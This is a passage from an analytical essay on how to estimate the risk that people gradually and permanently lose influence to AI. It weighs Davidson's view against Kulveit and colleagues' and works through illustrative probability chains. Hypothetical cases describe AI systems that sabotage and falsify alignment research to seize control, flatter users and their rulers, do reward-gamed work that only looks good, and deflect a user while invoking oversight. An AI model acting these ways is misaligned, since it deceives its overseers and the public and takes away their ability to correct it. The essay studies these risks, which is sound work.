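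Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this. He roughly defines a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. His 95% for the last premise of his argument relies on this definition, and he admits that he hadn't thought about that premise very much. The figure needs adjustment for gradual disempowerment because it assumes that misaligned systems are in charge. If the systems had been doing what their operators asked, the future they created might be better, or it might serve goals, such as quarterly profit, that nobody would choose for a civilisation.

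### What separates delegation from catastrophe

The clearest difference between delegating a decision and losing control of it is whether people can take it back. For an outcome to count as a catastrophe, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis dated October 2026, therefore requires both a loss of influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough. People can keep their influence without supervising every decision, but they need institutions through which they can change the purposes of AI systems and challenge their decisions. They might keep their formal authority after losing the practical ability to use it.

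For a given hazardous process, such as governments handing most of their work to AI, the analysis defines the chance that people keep their influence or regain it as

Q = 1 − P(permanent loss of influence, given the process).

Suppose that by 2060 AI systems write nearly every law and run nearly every firm, but people still have an 80% chance of regaining their influence. Q is then 0.8 even though people have little influence in 2060, and only the other 20% belongs in an estimate of existential catastrophe. (These numbers are invented, and the analysis offers none.) A long period without recovery wouldn't prove that the loss is permanent, so the forecaster has to explain why people would never regain their influence.

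A legal right to switch AI systems off is weak evidence that people could take back control. The board in 80,000 Hours' scenario had the right to overrule its AI, but using it would have done the company too much harm. A tax office would learn more about whether it could take back control by working without its AI systems for one day a year than by reading its contract with the supplier.

Consent matters as well. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. She has a lot of power over the players, but they agreed to it and she uses it for their benefit, so it would be odd to say that she disempowers them. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power, and suggests that power is more likely to be illegitimate when its holder could ignore people's interests or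 act against them. Carlsmith makes a similar point about humanity as a whole. He doesn't think people have a deep right to rule over AI systems, which might one day have just claims to political rights, and he thinks sharing power with them may turn out to be right. But he wants people to make that choice deliberately, understanding what they are doing.

Gradual disempowerment makes consent hard to identify, because no one asks people about the overall outcome. The owner of Hammer Co. agreed to buy the bots and the customers agreed to buy cheaper hammers, but none of them agreed to live in a society where people have no influence. If *Memetic Capture* is right that the loss starts in culture, asking people at the end wouldn't help much, since AI would already have changed what they wanted. They would have to consent before they depended on the systems. Even then, one generation would be deciding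 for all later ones, and the more future people there are who can't reverse its choice, the less its consent can justify that choice.

The number of people who lose influence is a separate question from whether they consented. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humanity as a species no longer shapes civilisation through any process in which people play a central part, including democracy and the whims of one dictator. By that definition, humanity isn't disenfranchised in a world run by a single person, although everyone else has lost their say. A forecaster who adopts this definition will exclude most forms of elite rule from the estimate, perhaps unintentionally.

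People's welfare doesn't always depend on their influence over civilisation. Bales uses "incapacitation" to mean the loss of people's ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a meaningful life. People could lose their influence and keep all of these abilities. Their welfare helps us judge how bad that loss is, but not whether it is permanent.

### Four cases

The table applies these tests to four futures.

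| Future | Can people take control back? | Did they agree? | Who loses influence? | How do people live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI does most of the work of government, under arrangements people can revoke | Yes, at a cost they could bear | Yes, knowing the terms | Nobody permanently | Well |
| Comfortable dependence that nobody can undo | No | Only to each small step | Nearly everyone | Well, while the systems provide for them |
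| Rule by a few people who control the AI systems | Only the rulers can | Only the rulers did | Everyone else | As the rulers choose |
| People can't secure food or land | Probably not, once they have nothing to bargain with | No | Nearly everyone | Very badly, if they survive |

Revocable delegation isn't a catastrophe on any of the definitions above, and it may be what Davidson has in mind. It should contribute to an estimate only through the chance that it later becomes one of the other three. That chance could be large. Each year that an AI system does a job well, fewer people learn how to do the job without it, so an arrangement that people could cancel in its first year may be practically permanent by its thirtieth, even if the law hasn't changed.

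Comfortable dependence is the hardest outcome to classify. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* imagines people living like housecats among much more powerful creatures, mostly cared for but unable to understand what those creatures are doing. The commenter considers this an "okayish" future and has trouble imagining a better one for people who remain as they are today. But people would not have consented to this future and could not reverse it, which counts against it. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on how much better things could have been and on whether the powerful creatures are doing anything worthwhile. According to the failure-mode analysis, anyone who thinks successors could carry on humanity's prospects would have to define what continuity means and change the classification to match.

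People disagree about elite rule for a different reason. Another commenter on the same review argued that humanity's potential would "technically" be fulfilled if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed nearly everyone except his ideological allies, so long as his AI systems still took orders and he went on to have a very rich life. On this view, it doesn't matter which humans fulfil humanity's potential or what they value. A third reader found this disgusting and said it would terribly impoverish human diversity and values. The definitions support the third reader more. Bostrom's definition concerns the potential for *desirable* development, and Forethought counts a stable global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes as an existential catastrophe. But Forethought also observes that a permanent dictator could make the future anything from the worst possible to the best possible,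 depending on what the dictator wanted. Estimating the existential risk from elite rule therefore requires some view of who the rulers would be.

Nobody disputes that it would be catastrophic for people to lose the ability to secure food or land, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. The only doubt is whether the catastrophe would be existential. A famine that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if the survivors then regained control and rebuilt.

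### A low p(doom) with a high chance of disempowerment

A commenter on an online forum argued that people who quote a p(doom) should say whether it includes permanent disempowerment, since that could account for most of the probability. By this the commenter meant futures where people survive but can never match AI systems in development or influence. The commenter said that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers such futures, but many people don't call them doom. An optimist who puts doom at 10% to 20% might therefore implicitly put existential catastrophe at 90% to 98%.

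The two figures are consistent as long as they are answers to different questions. An optimist might give extinction 15%, comfortable but permanent disempowerment 78%, and everything else 7%. With the same beliefs about what will happen, this person would put the probability of doom at 15% but should put the probability that humanity permanently loses most of its potential at 93%.

*Levels of Doom*, another forum essay, suggests why people conflate the two. Many already feel that they have little influence and that their lives are fine, so a future of comfortable disempowerment looks much like the present with better medicine. The essay also argues that some popular reassurances apply only to extinction. If AI systems care about people just enough to keep them alive, that is a reason to lower the 15% but not the 78%. The 78% may even rise, because in some futures people who would have died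 would instead live on without power.

The 90% to 98% is one commenter's guess about what other people implicitly believe, and no survey supports it. It also relies on the demanding standard in *Levels of Doom*, where a good future gives people the resources and freedom to become far more than human if they wish, with no permanent ceiling on how much they matter. A society that governed itself democratically around its own star, while AI systems took the other galaxies, would fail that standard. Another participant in the forum discussion thought that giving humans the solar system and AI the rest sounded like a good outcome. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about people losing influence over the institutions that govern their own lives, which might or might not happen in such a world.

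The commenter's category also includes sudden takeovers by AI systems that then spare everyone, so a forecaster can't treat the extra 70 or 80 points as the risk of gradual disempowerment alone. The argument does show that deciding whether to count comfortable futures as catastrophes could change an estimate more than any realistic disagreement about the chance of extinction.

### Weighing by lost value

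So far each future has either counted as a catastrophe or not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of comfortable dependence and that this future is worth 60% of the best one people could have had. A forecaster who defines a catastrophe as losing more than 50% of the possible value adds nothing to the estimate for this future, while one who sets the threshold at 30% adds all 20 percentage points. Weighting each future by the value lost avoids this jump. Comfortable dependence loses 40% of the possible value, so it adds 20% × 40% = 8 percentage points.

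If there is also a 10% chance of extinction, and extinction loses everything, the total is 10 or 30 percentage points when outcomes are counted by threshold, depending on where the threshold is set, and 18 when they are weighted by how much is lost. The 18 is the share of the best possible future that people should expect to lose, not the probability of a particular event, so it isn't directly comparable with an ordinary p(doom).

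Bostrom recognised the limits of yes-or-no counting. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. Forethought thinks they may well vary continuously, and gives a hypothetical example where counting catastrophes leads to the wrong decision. In the example, advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%.

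Forethought divides the effect of such a choice into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with the best case set at 100 and a catastrophe at zero. Then

change in expected value = (new P − old P) × old K + new P × (new K − old K).

Creating the world government raises the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from 99% to 100% but lowers the value of the outcome from 100 to 95. The net change is (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, favours the government because only the one-point gain counts under that rule. Anyone who weighs by lost value would reject the government. Comfortable dependence is more like the 5% loss than the bioweapon, except that the value lost to dependence might be 5% or 95% depending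 on whom one asks.

People who prefer to count by threshold can argue that middling futures are rare. One argument for this, which Forethought attributes to Bostrom, is that any civilisation that is good enough will gradually approach the best possible one. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is morally right and not care. The reply applies at least as well to a society of AI systems competing for resources, since they would have no reason to adopt better values unless those values helped them compete.

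Value may also have a ceiling that many futures come close to. Forethought describes a society of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with little suffering and no war. Most people would say this is nearly as good as anyone could hope for, and they wouldn't risk it for a tiny chance of something grander. If they are right, losing the distant galaxies matters very little, and comfortable dependence is bad mainly to the extent that people's freedom and say in their own affairs are part of what makes the society good. Forethought considers this view too uncertain to justify counting only catastrophes, but it is a reasonable argument for giving comfortable dependence a small weight.

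A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, defends something closer to the old method. The commenter's intuition is that most arrangements that could permanently move us away from the best outcomes would leave a world less than 10% as good. If comfortable dependence were worth only 5% of the best future, the same 20% chance would count as 19 points by weight and 20 by threshold, so the choice of method would hardly matter. The methods differ substantially only for futures of middling value and for futures worse than extinction, which a threshold treats like any other catastrophe. If a cruel permanent dictatorship were half as bad as the best future is good, a 2% chance of it would count as 3 points by weight (2% × 150%) and 2 by threshold.

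The weakness of weighting is that someone has to choose the 60%. A person who values the galaxies might choose a number near zero, and one who mainly values comfort might choose 95%. If both give this future a 20% chance, it adds about 20 points to the first person's weighted risk and 1 point to the second's. Averaging the two gives a number that represents neither view. Forethought's *Better Futures* keeps the factual and moral questions further apart by separating the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century ("Surviving") from the expected value of the future if people do avoid it ("Flourishing"). In the invented example, with extinction at 10%, comfortable dependence at 20% and the best future at 70%, Surviving is 90% and Flourishing is about 91%. Multiplying them gives 82%, the same as subtracting the 18 points of weighted risk from 100.

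Flourishing still combines the probability of comfortable dependence with how good it would be, so a forecaster would do better to publish the 20% probability and the 60% value as well. A reader who accepts the 20% but would hate to live that way can then replace the 60% without guessing how much it contributed to the total.

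## Whether it is already counted as misalignment or concentration of power

Before adding comfortable dependence to an estimate of AI risk, a forecaster needs to know whether the estimate already includes it. Many estimates include misaligned AI, and some also include a small group taking control. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help such a group stage a coup, thinks these two risks already cover the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment. He calls gradual disempowerment a useful way of looking at both risks, but not an important risk of its own.

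He set this out in rough notes after spending a couple of days on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, and Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied in equally rough comments. Some of the disagreement turned out to be about terminology.

### Davidson's argument

Suppose AI does all paid work and does it as its owners want. Human wages disappear, but people still own the data centres, robots and land, which now produce far more than before. If AI systems receive no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to people. If they do receive wages, Davidson expects competition to push these down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone with more computing hardware can create more workers. The systems would then have nothing left to save. If they earned more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the proceeds to people. The owners wouldn't need investing skill, since they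 could have an AI system invest for them.

Their money would also give them influence over culture, because they would still decide what to pay for even if AI systems made nearly everything they read and watch. Davidson accepts that some content will exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he expects the people it harms to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing.

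Davidson makes a similar argument about the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. Each of them could ask a truthful, superintelligent assistant where current policies were heading. If it said everyone would lose control, including them, they'd have strong selfish reasons to change course. He compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once, but both can do better over time by cooperating because each can punish the other later. AI could help them negotiate. As a last resort, they could retreat to bunkers while their AI systems competed, then come out and take control of whatever the systems had won.

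None of this protects people who own little and hold no office. Davidson accepts that they could lose their influence once the state no longer needs their work. But some people would still be in charge, so he counts this as power concentration. If the owners and rulers lose control too, he thinks the most plausible explanation is that their AI systems failed to represent them, which he counts as misalignment.

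Davidson does think there are coherent scenarios where all humans lose power even though people have solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses that these are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". This ratio is hard to use because he doesn't say whether he is comparing these scenarios with each of those risks separately or with the two combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extreme power concentration has a 10% chance and a catastrophe from misalignment has a 20% chance. A tenth of one or the other is 1% or 2%, while a tenth of the two together is 3%, if they don't overlap. He also doesn't say whether he is assuming that people solve alignment. If they have a 50% chance of solving it, a 2% overall chance that they solve it and everyone still loses power is a 4% chance given that they solve it.

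His ratio compares "misalignment-caused catastrophe" only with cases where alignment succeeds and everyone loses power anyway. The first category could include a slow loss of influence to AI systems that are only mildly misaligned, which many people would call gradual disempowerment. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as a takeover by rogue AI.

### Owning capital without controlling it

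Kulveit doubts that owning shares would protect people as well as Davidson expects, because it is hard to buy a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. One of his co-authors added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice. But as a commenter replied, such rules would exclude AI systems at least as firmly as people. They would mainly favour the few people who could invest, which is the power concentration that Davidson predicts.

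The stability of property rights is a more serious problem for Davidson's argument. Owners keep their property because a state enforces their claims to it. Davidson says this is already true and asks why it would matter more after wages disappear. A co-author of the paper answered that someone who loses her savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Without wages, every owner would depend on their property as the pensioner depends on his pension.

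Duvenaud told Wiblin that the English aristocracy missed most of the new wealth from the Industrial Revolution, even though beforehand they owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings, who once had absolute power, became figureheads. Kulveit adds that Britain's tax authority descends from bodies that have collected customs for the Crown since about the 13th century. It still works in the King's name, but the King no longer has much say over the taxes or how the government spends them.

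A commenter objected that kings didn't lose power slowly and quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up power partly because they had seen what could happen. By this reasoning, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others. These cases show that legal owners can lose control of what they own, but the power always went to other people, so none is an example of everyone losing control.

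Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep "some small rent forever", but he worries that they'd be very vulnerable. He imagines a family living in great luxury on one acre, in a machine economy perhaps thousands of times larger than today's. The government or others in the economy come to see the family as decadent, because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. The family still has its income at that point, but no way to defend it.

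Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also denies that ownership brings control. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he considers a world where everyone has a superintelligent system that obeys only its user. In that world, the best way to achieve a goal is to let the system pursue it freely. Owners who insist on approving each decision lose to those who don't, so people soon stop making the decisions at any level. This doesn't require the systems to disobey, misunderstand their instructions or collude.

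This shows that owners might stop making decisions but still get what they asked for. Davidson, who thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, wouldn't count that as a loss. Another critic of the paper makes the same point by asking who spends the profits. If the owners do, they still have power. They would lose it only if competition also stopped them from spending, for example because any firm that paid its owners would fall behind firms that reinvested everything. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud describes an outcome like this, with AI that is aligned to particular people or groups and a civilisation that pursues growth for its own sake. The critics ask why no owner in that scenario would ever take the money out.

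### What a truthful assistant could do

Davidson's argument about rulers depends heavily on truthful AI assistants. Kulveit asks whose assistants they would be. If a government's AI systems are aligned to the state in general, officials may end up approving whatever they propose. If the systems are aligned to the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight.

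Kulveit imagines someone asking a wise, well-behaved AI system whether society is on a path to gradual disempowerment. The system politely says yes, and that avoiding this would take a massive reform of the government. It then says it can't advise on destabilising the government, because this would be illegal and its government-aligned overseers are watching, and offers mental health advice instead. The system is truthful and follows its institution's rules, but it doesn't help the person prevent disempowerment.

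Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the system's goals, and why a system aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. These questions are hardest to answer for the early years, when officials can still change the systems. Kulveit answers that even today, the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than directs it. If he's right, Davidson's few dozen people have less freedom to act on good advice than their titles suggest.

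Leaders also have to want the advice. One of Kulveit's co-authors points out that they already appoint and listen to bad advisers. Another commenter proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that satisfies people's preferences doesn't make them any wiser. Someone may want both to stay safe and never to question a cherished belief. If the belief is dangerous, the system can't satisfy both preferences, so the person could follow the belief into disaster without any failure of alignment. Developers could build a system that overrides the belief for the person's own good, but then the system would be steering people, and the wisdom would have to come from the developers.

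This weakens Davidson's inference from the outcome to the cause. If everyone loses control, their AI systems may have failed to serve them, or may have served wishes that people later regretted. Davidson could reply that someone will listen even if most people don't, and that those who do will keep some power. That reply is reasonable if each person can protect their own share of power, but it fails when safety depends on nearly everyone. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty to end a race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

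Mowshowitz partly agrees with Davidson here. If people had already solved alignment, he writes, they could ask an aligned system smarter than themselves how to prevent gradual disempowerment, and this "could work". He wouldn't make it the main plan, because people might first do something they can't reverse, such as making very powerful systems available to everyone. It could then be too late to carry out the system's advice, even if the advice was excellent.

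### Why knowing may not be enough

Even a ruler who wants the truth and gets it may have reasons to carry on. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines people accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which their AI takes over their domain. Each person who accepts puts pressure on the others, who need power now if they want to have any later. Davidson replied that this seems to involve misaligned AI, because otherwise people could hand their domains to systems that represented their interests. The co-author disagreed, saying that circumstances sometimes force people to choose between short-term and long-term goals, and that more capable AI makes the competition fiercer.

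The co-author's main worry was slightly different. Suppose researchers know how to align AI, but aligned systems perform worse than misaligned ones. Competition may then stop firms from using the solution, leaving misaligned systems to run the economy even though a method for aligning them exists. Davidson can count this future as misalignment, while Kulveit and colleagues can use it to show that a technical solution isn't enough.

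A defender of the paper offered a toy model. Two groups of people each ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible by the end of the week, but group B also asks its AI to make sure its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, the defender expects group A to win, although its people will have lost control to their AI. The critic who had asked about profits wondered why both groups couldn't survive, and suggested that the important question was whether staying in charge would put a group at a disadvantage once or continually.

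The arithmetic supports him on how much this matters. If staying in charge reduces group B's power relative to group A by 10% once, B keeps 90% of its relative position for good. If it loses another 10% every year, B has about 35% left after ten years and 0.5% after fifty. The critic expected something closer to a one-time loss, and the defender expected a recurring one. Neither had evidence that could settle the question, and much of the wider dispute depends on the answer.

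Agreements could remove the disadvantage by applying the same condition to everyone. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy, because governments can regulate companies and only a few states lead in AI. His opponents reply that negotiators can fail even when everyone would gain, since there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Mowshowitz argues that if people can't coordinate to pause AI development, they are even less likely to stop everyone from using AI. Duvenaud told Wiblin that voters may keep choosing politicians who promise to protect human jobs or keep people in charge, and then find that competition leaves these politicians no workable way to do it.

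But the rulers in Davidson's argument only need to stay in charge of the automated systems, not stop automation, and the critic thinks self-interest might be enough without any agreement. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they'd vote against arrangements that would take it away. For all of them to lose it, they would have to make the same enormous mistake, or each would have to find that protecting their power isn't worth the effort or sacrifice.

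Another critic expects three conditions that make it less likely that everyone loses control: AI aligned well enough to prevent serious lying, limits on AI rights, and no hot global war. One author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three fully breaking down, but expected the limits on AI rights to weaken first. Legal rights would matter to Davidson's economic argument, because AI systems that could own property could keep what they earned. Davidson says that without strong evidence of deep alignment, he would want a human to own any company that AI runs.

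The critic still saw gaps in the account. He asked for a simple story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no person endorses. He also asked why, if everyone were starving while society built gold statues for AI gods, a politician couldn't win an election by promising to stop building them.

### Somewhat misaligned AI

Davidson also wrote the strongest opposing case he could, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, AI systems don't seek power but aren't fully aligned. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the systems for different customers. The systems pursue their own preferences when they can get away with it, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind.

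People gradually change their beliefs to fit what they are doing. They say they are in no position to judge an AI system that wants to spend resources on making paperclips. Some decide that AI deserves to inherit the future, and others say they don't care what happens more than twenty years from now. Few customers want to hear that they are wasting humanity's prospects, so companies sell them systems that flatter them and play down the risk. A minority still sees the problem and invests to keep its share of the economy, but its members dislike the business, start fewer AI companies, and also have to use misaligned systems to keep up. In the end, anyone who wants to compete must deploy systems that direct more than 99% of the value towards their own goals and return only the small remainder.

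Hundreds of officials, executives and owners would have to agree to stop this, but their selfish reasons to act are weak because they don't expect to die from it. Checking an agreement is also difficult. One country's AI can't confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI, which nobody has verified either, might pass on its secrets.

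Davidson considers this a coherent threat, distinct from power-seeking AI. He compares it to Christiano's slow story with somewhat better alignment. But he doubts that culture would change so much, partly because radical change often happens as an older generation dies off, which he doesn't expect here. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that older people usually lose most of their influence well before they die, when they stop working and lose touch with the people who shape culture. Davidson also expects fewer people to hold power than the story assumes, so they could cooperate more easily.

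His more general objection is that AI might not stay somewhat misaligned for long. The loss of influence would take years, and during that time people could ask millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, to improve alignment. If the systems were already fairly well aligned, they would make progress, and their better-aligned successors would make more. If they weren't, the research would fail, perhaps because the systems were secretly sabotaging it. Sabotage would make this an ordinary case of power-seeking AI.

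Davidson also recognises that AI systems may do poor alignment research without trying to hide anything or stop people from improving oversight, simply because their training rewards work that looks good. He thinks people would probably notice, but he isn't certain they could fix it. Alignment could also get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complicated, so that even millions of researchers don't catch up. And companies might build systems that excel at profitable tasks but are poor at alignment research.

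The stability argument works best if people want honest alignment research and can recognise it, but in Davidson's story they increasingly want neither honesty nor warnings. He accepts that the middle state might persist, or that people might learn how to align AI and then choose not to make it truthful or loyal to human interests. He says the idea of gradual disempowerment is most useful in these worlds. He still finds it hard to believe that companies would lack truthful systems for internal use, since their employees would have strong reasons to want them.

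Even where AI is misaligned, the misalignment may be only part of the cause. A commenter noted that fairly serious misalignment might not lead to catastrophe if the economy still needed people. One reply added that even terribly misaligned governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. The same flaw in an AI system could therefore do far less harm in a society that needs its workers than in one that doesn't, and counting the whole loss as misalignment hides that difference.

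### Three meanings of misalignment

Kulveit replied that the debate needed a clearer definition of misalignment. He wrote that, by a fairly common standard, an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI systems meet this standard and power doesn't end up with a few people. He agrees that the threat depends on misalignment if "aligned" means doing what humanity would want after careful reflection.

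Davidson found this clarification useful but still disagreed. If AI systems met Kulveit's standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he worries about power-seeking AI. So they disagree about both terminology and what competition does to people whose AI obeys them.

In the narrowest sense, which Carlsmith's 5% estimate uses, misalignment means that AI systems seek power nobody intended them to have, usually while hiding it. A wider sense includes any departure from what developers or users intend, such as an assistant that flatters its user or a system that scores well on a test without doing the task. Kulveit and colleagues use the widest sense, calling whole institutions misaligned even when every AI system in them obeys.

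Duvenaud himself has described gradual disempowerment as perhaps a subset or extension of alignment, although he thinks working on it may require different skills. This fits the widest meaning of misalignment. But if any failure of institutions counts as misalignment, gradual disempowerment is misalignment by definition, and a forecaster can't tell from that whether Carlsmith's 5% includes it.

The middle meaning also leaves open whose intentions count. In 80,000 Hours' account of Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems follow human directions but optimize for measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people. A media company might tell its AI to increase viewing time, and the AI might do this by making viewers addicted. The AI would have done what the company asked, but not what the viewers wanted, and perhaps not what the company's owners would have asked for after more thought.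 One forecaster could call this AI misaligned, while another could call it obedient and blame the company.

### Four cases

In a hypothetical country in 2070, AI runs nearly everything and most people have no way to change the country's direction. It could have reached this point in four ways.

- **Sabotage:** The AI systems wanted control from the start. They made themselves useful to every ministry, falsified the research that was meant to check them, and ignored orders once nobody could enforce them.
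- **Flattery:** The systems never sought power, but their training rewarded answers that people liked. They reassured everyone, including the rulers, while spending more and more of the country's resources on projects that no person valued.
- **Dividends:** Every system did what its owner wanted. Five hundred families owned all of them, and the state stopped needing anyone else.
- **Rivalry:** The systems obeyed, and they truthfully told the country's leaders where automation would end. The leaders carried on because a rival state would otherwise have overtaken them. One decision at a time, they gave up the ability to redirect the systems, and now nobody can.

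| Case | AI secretly seeks power | AI departs from intent | Institutions fail people | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flattery | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dividends | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rivalry | No | No | Yes | No |

Carlsmith's estimate already includes sabotage that causes enough damage and happens by 2070, but not flattery, because the systems that flatter never seek power. A forecaster who accepts Davidson's whole argument and agrees that flattery is a kind of misalignment would therefore still have to add it to Carlsmith's figure. An estimate that covered every catastrophe from AI that departs from its users' intentions would already include flattery.

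Dividends counts as power concentration if a forecaster defines power concentration by its outcome. An estimate of the risk of AI-enabled coups would miss it, because the families never seized anything. Davidson describes elites who let markets, competition and cultural change run their course until everyone else has lost power. He considers this a different route from a coup, and he worries more about coups because they concentrate power further.

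The boundary between dividends and rivalry can be hard to find. Duvenaud suggested to Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and unlimited time to protest, the state might collapse unless it restricted their freedom. Any party in power would face the same pressure. The officials who impose the restrictions have concentrated power if they can still decide what the state does, but if competition with other states forces every important decision, they have lost power too, even though they remain in office.

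Rivalry is the case that the existing categories leave out. The AI systems don't seek power or depart from their instructions, and no group of people ends up in control. Only the widest meaning of misalignment covers it, which estimates of risk from misaligned AI don't usually use. An estimate of AI takeover might include it if the forecaster counts any world governed by AI systems without human values, however they gained control. Even then, the forecaster would have to decide whether systems that faithfully pursue growth on their leaders' orders lack human values or are only following bad orders.

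Davidson would ask exactly when leaders with truthful advisers gave up their last means of control, and why none of them refused. Kulveit and colleagues have answers to this, but they don't give a detailed scenario in which each step looks likely. Of the four cases, only rivalry falls on the less likely side of Davidson's guessed tenfold ratio. He takes flattery more seriously, but it falls on the other side, among the catastrophes that misalignment causes.

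## How to estimate the probability, and from what evidence

Davidson's tenfold ratio compares one guess with another, so a forecaster needs another way to estimate the probability of the slow loss itself. Carlsmith's method of chaining conditional probabilities works here too.

A forecaster can start with Chin (2025), *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which maps how six catastrophic risks could unfold. Its path for gradual loss of control has three steps: AI systems become generally capable, they displace human labour, and people lose their autonomy. Chin assigns no probabilities and presents the path as a single scenario, based on Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy. Because people want AI to be capable, Chin expects most of the protection to come between the second and third steps, from how society manages AI and whether people can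 still meet their needs. A forecaster therefore needs to add separate steps for whether that protection fails and whether the failure lasts.

| Step | Invented probability, given the earlier steps | Running product | What an estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do most human work more cheaply than people can | 80% | 80% | Forecasts by researchers |
| 2. Firms and governments hand over the work and the decisions | 80% | 64% | Good data on use, little on who decides |
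| 3. Most people lose their income or their political leverage | 60% | 38.4% | Indirect data on wages and oil states |
| 4. Attempts to correct this fail for at least a generation | 40% | 15.4% | Historical analogies and judgement |
| 5. The loss is permanent | 50% | 7.7% | Theory and judgement |

These numbers only show how the arithmetic works, and they assume that the first three steps happen by 2100.

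### How far the last two steps move the answer

Suppose the forecaster keeps the first three probabilities and changes the other two.

| | Loss is permanent: 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fails: 20% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Correction fails: 40% | 3.1% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Correction fails: 80% | 6.1% | 15.4% | 24.6% |

The highest answer is sixteen times the lowest. Raising the first step from 70% to 90% only increases the total from 6.7% to 8.6%. The later steps account for most of the spread because people know so little about them that 20% and 80% are both defensible. All five steps have equal weight in the calculation, since doubling any one of them doubles the product.

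Multiplying can also give an answer that is too low, because the chain describes only one route by which people could lose their influence. A government might automate its army, police and tax collection while most people still had jobs, so people would lose their influence even though the chain's first step had not happened. Or people might keep their jobs and votes while AI gradually changed what they wanted, as *Memetic Capture* argues. If these two routes have chances of 4% and 3%, the total is between the chain's 7.7% (if they happen only together with the first route) and 14.7% (if no two routes happen together).

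Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give the wrong answer when the same unknown fact affects several of them. For example, the last two steps might each have a probability of 20% if institutions are resilient and 80% if they are fragile. A forecaster who thinks these two cases equally likely might put 50% in each step and get 9.6% for the whole sequence. But the two cases give 1.5% and 24.6%, which average 13.1%. The lower figure comes from treating the two steps as independent. If correction has failed for thirty years, that is a reason to think the loss will last, and the probability for the fifth step should reflect it.

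Adding steps has a similar effect, because people seldom give any step more than 90%. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, even if all ten are actually close to certain.

### Whether AI can do the work

The broadest evidence for the first step is still what researchers expect. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date for full automation was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question was worded. A forecaster with a 2100 deadline would get a high probability from the first date and a fairly low one from the second. The step requires automating only most work, which is easier than automating all of it, but it also requires AI to be cheaper than people, which capability tests don't measure.

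Evidence that AI systems are dangerous doesn't help much in estimating this probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could let an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible".

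Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to mean that some evidence points towards the risk but has serious limitations. They say explicitly that the phrase isn't a probability. It also doesn't cover gradual disempowerment. No study in the review reliably showed how systems behave in ordinary use, and the systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

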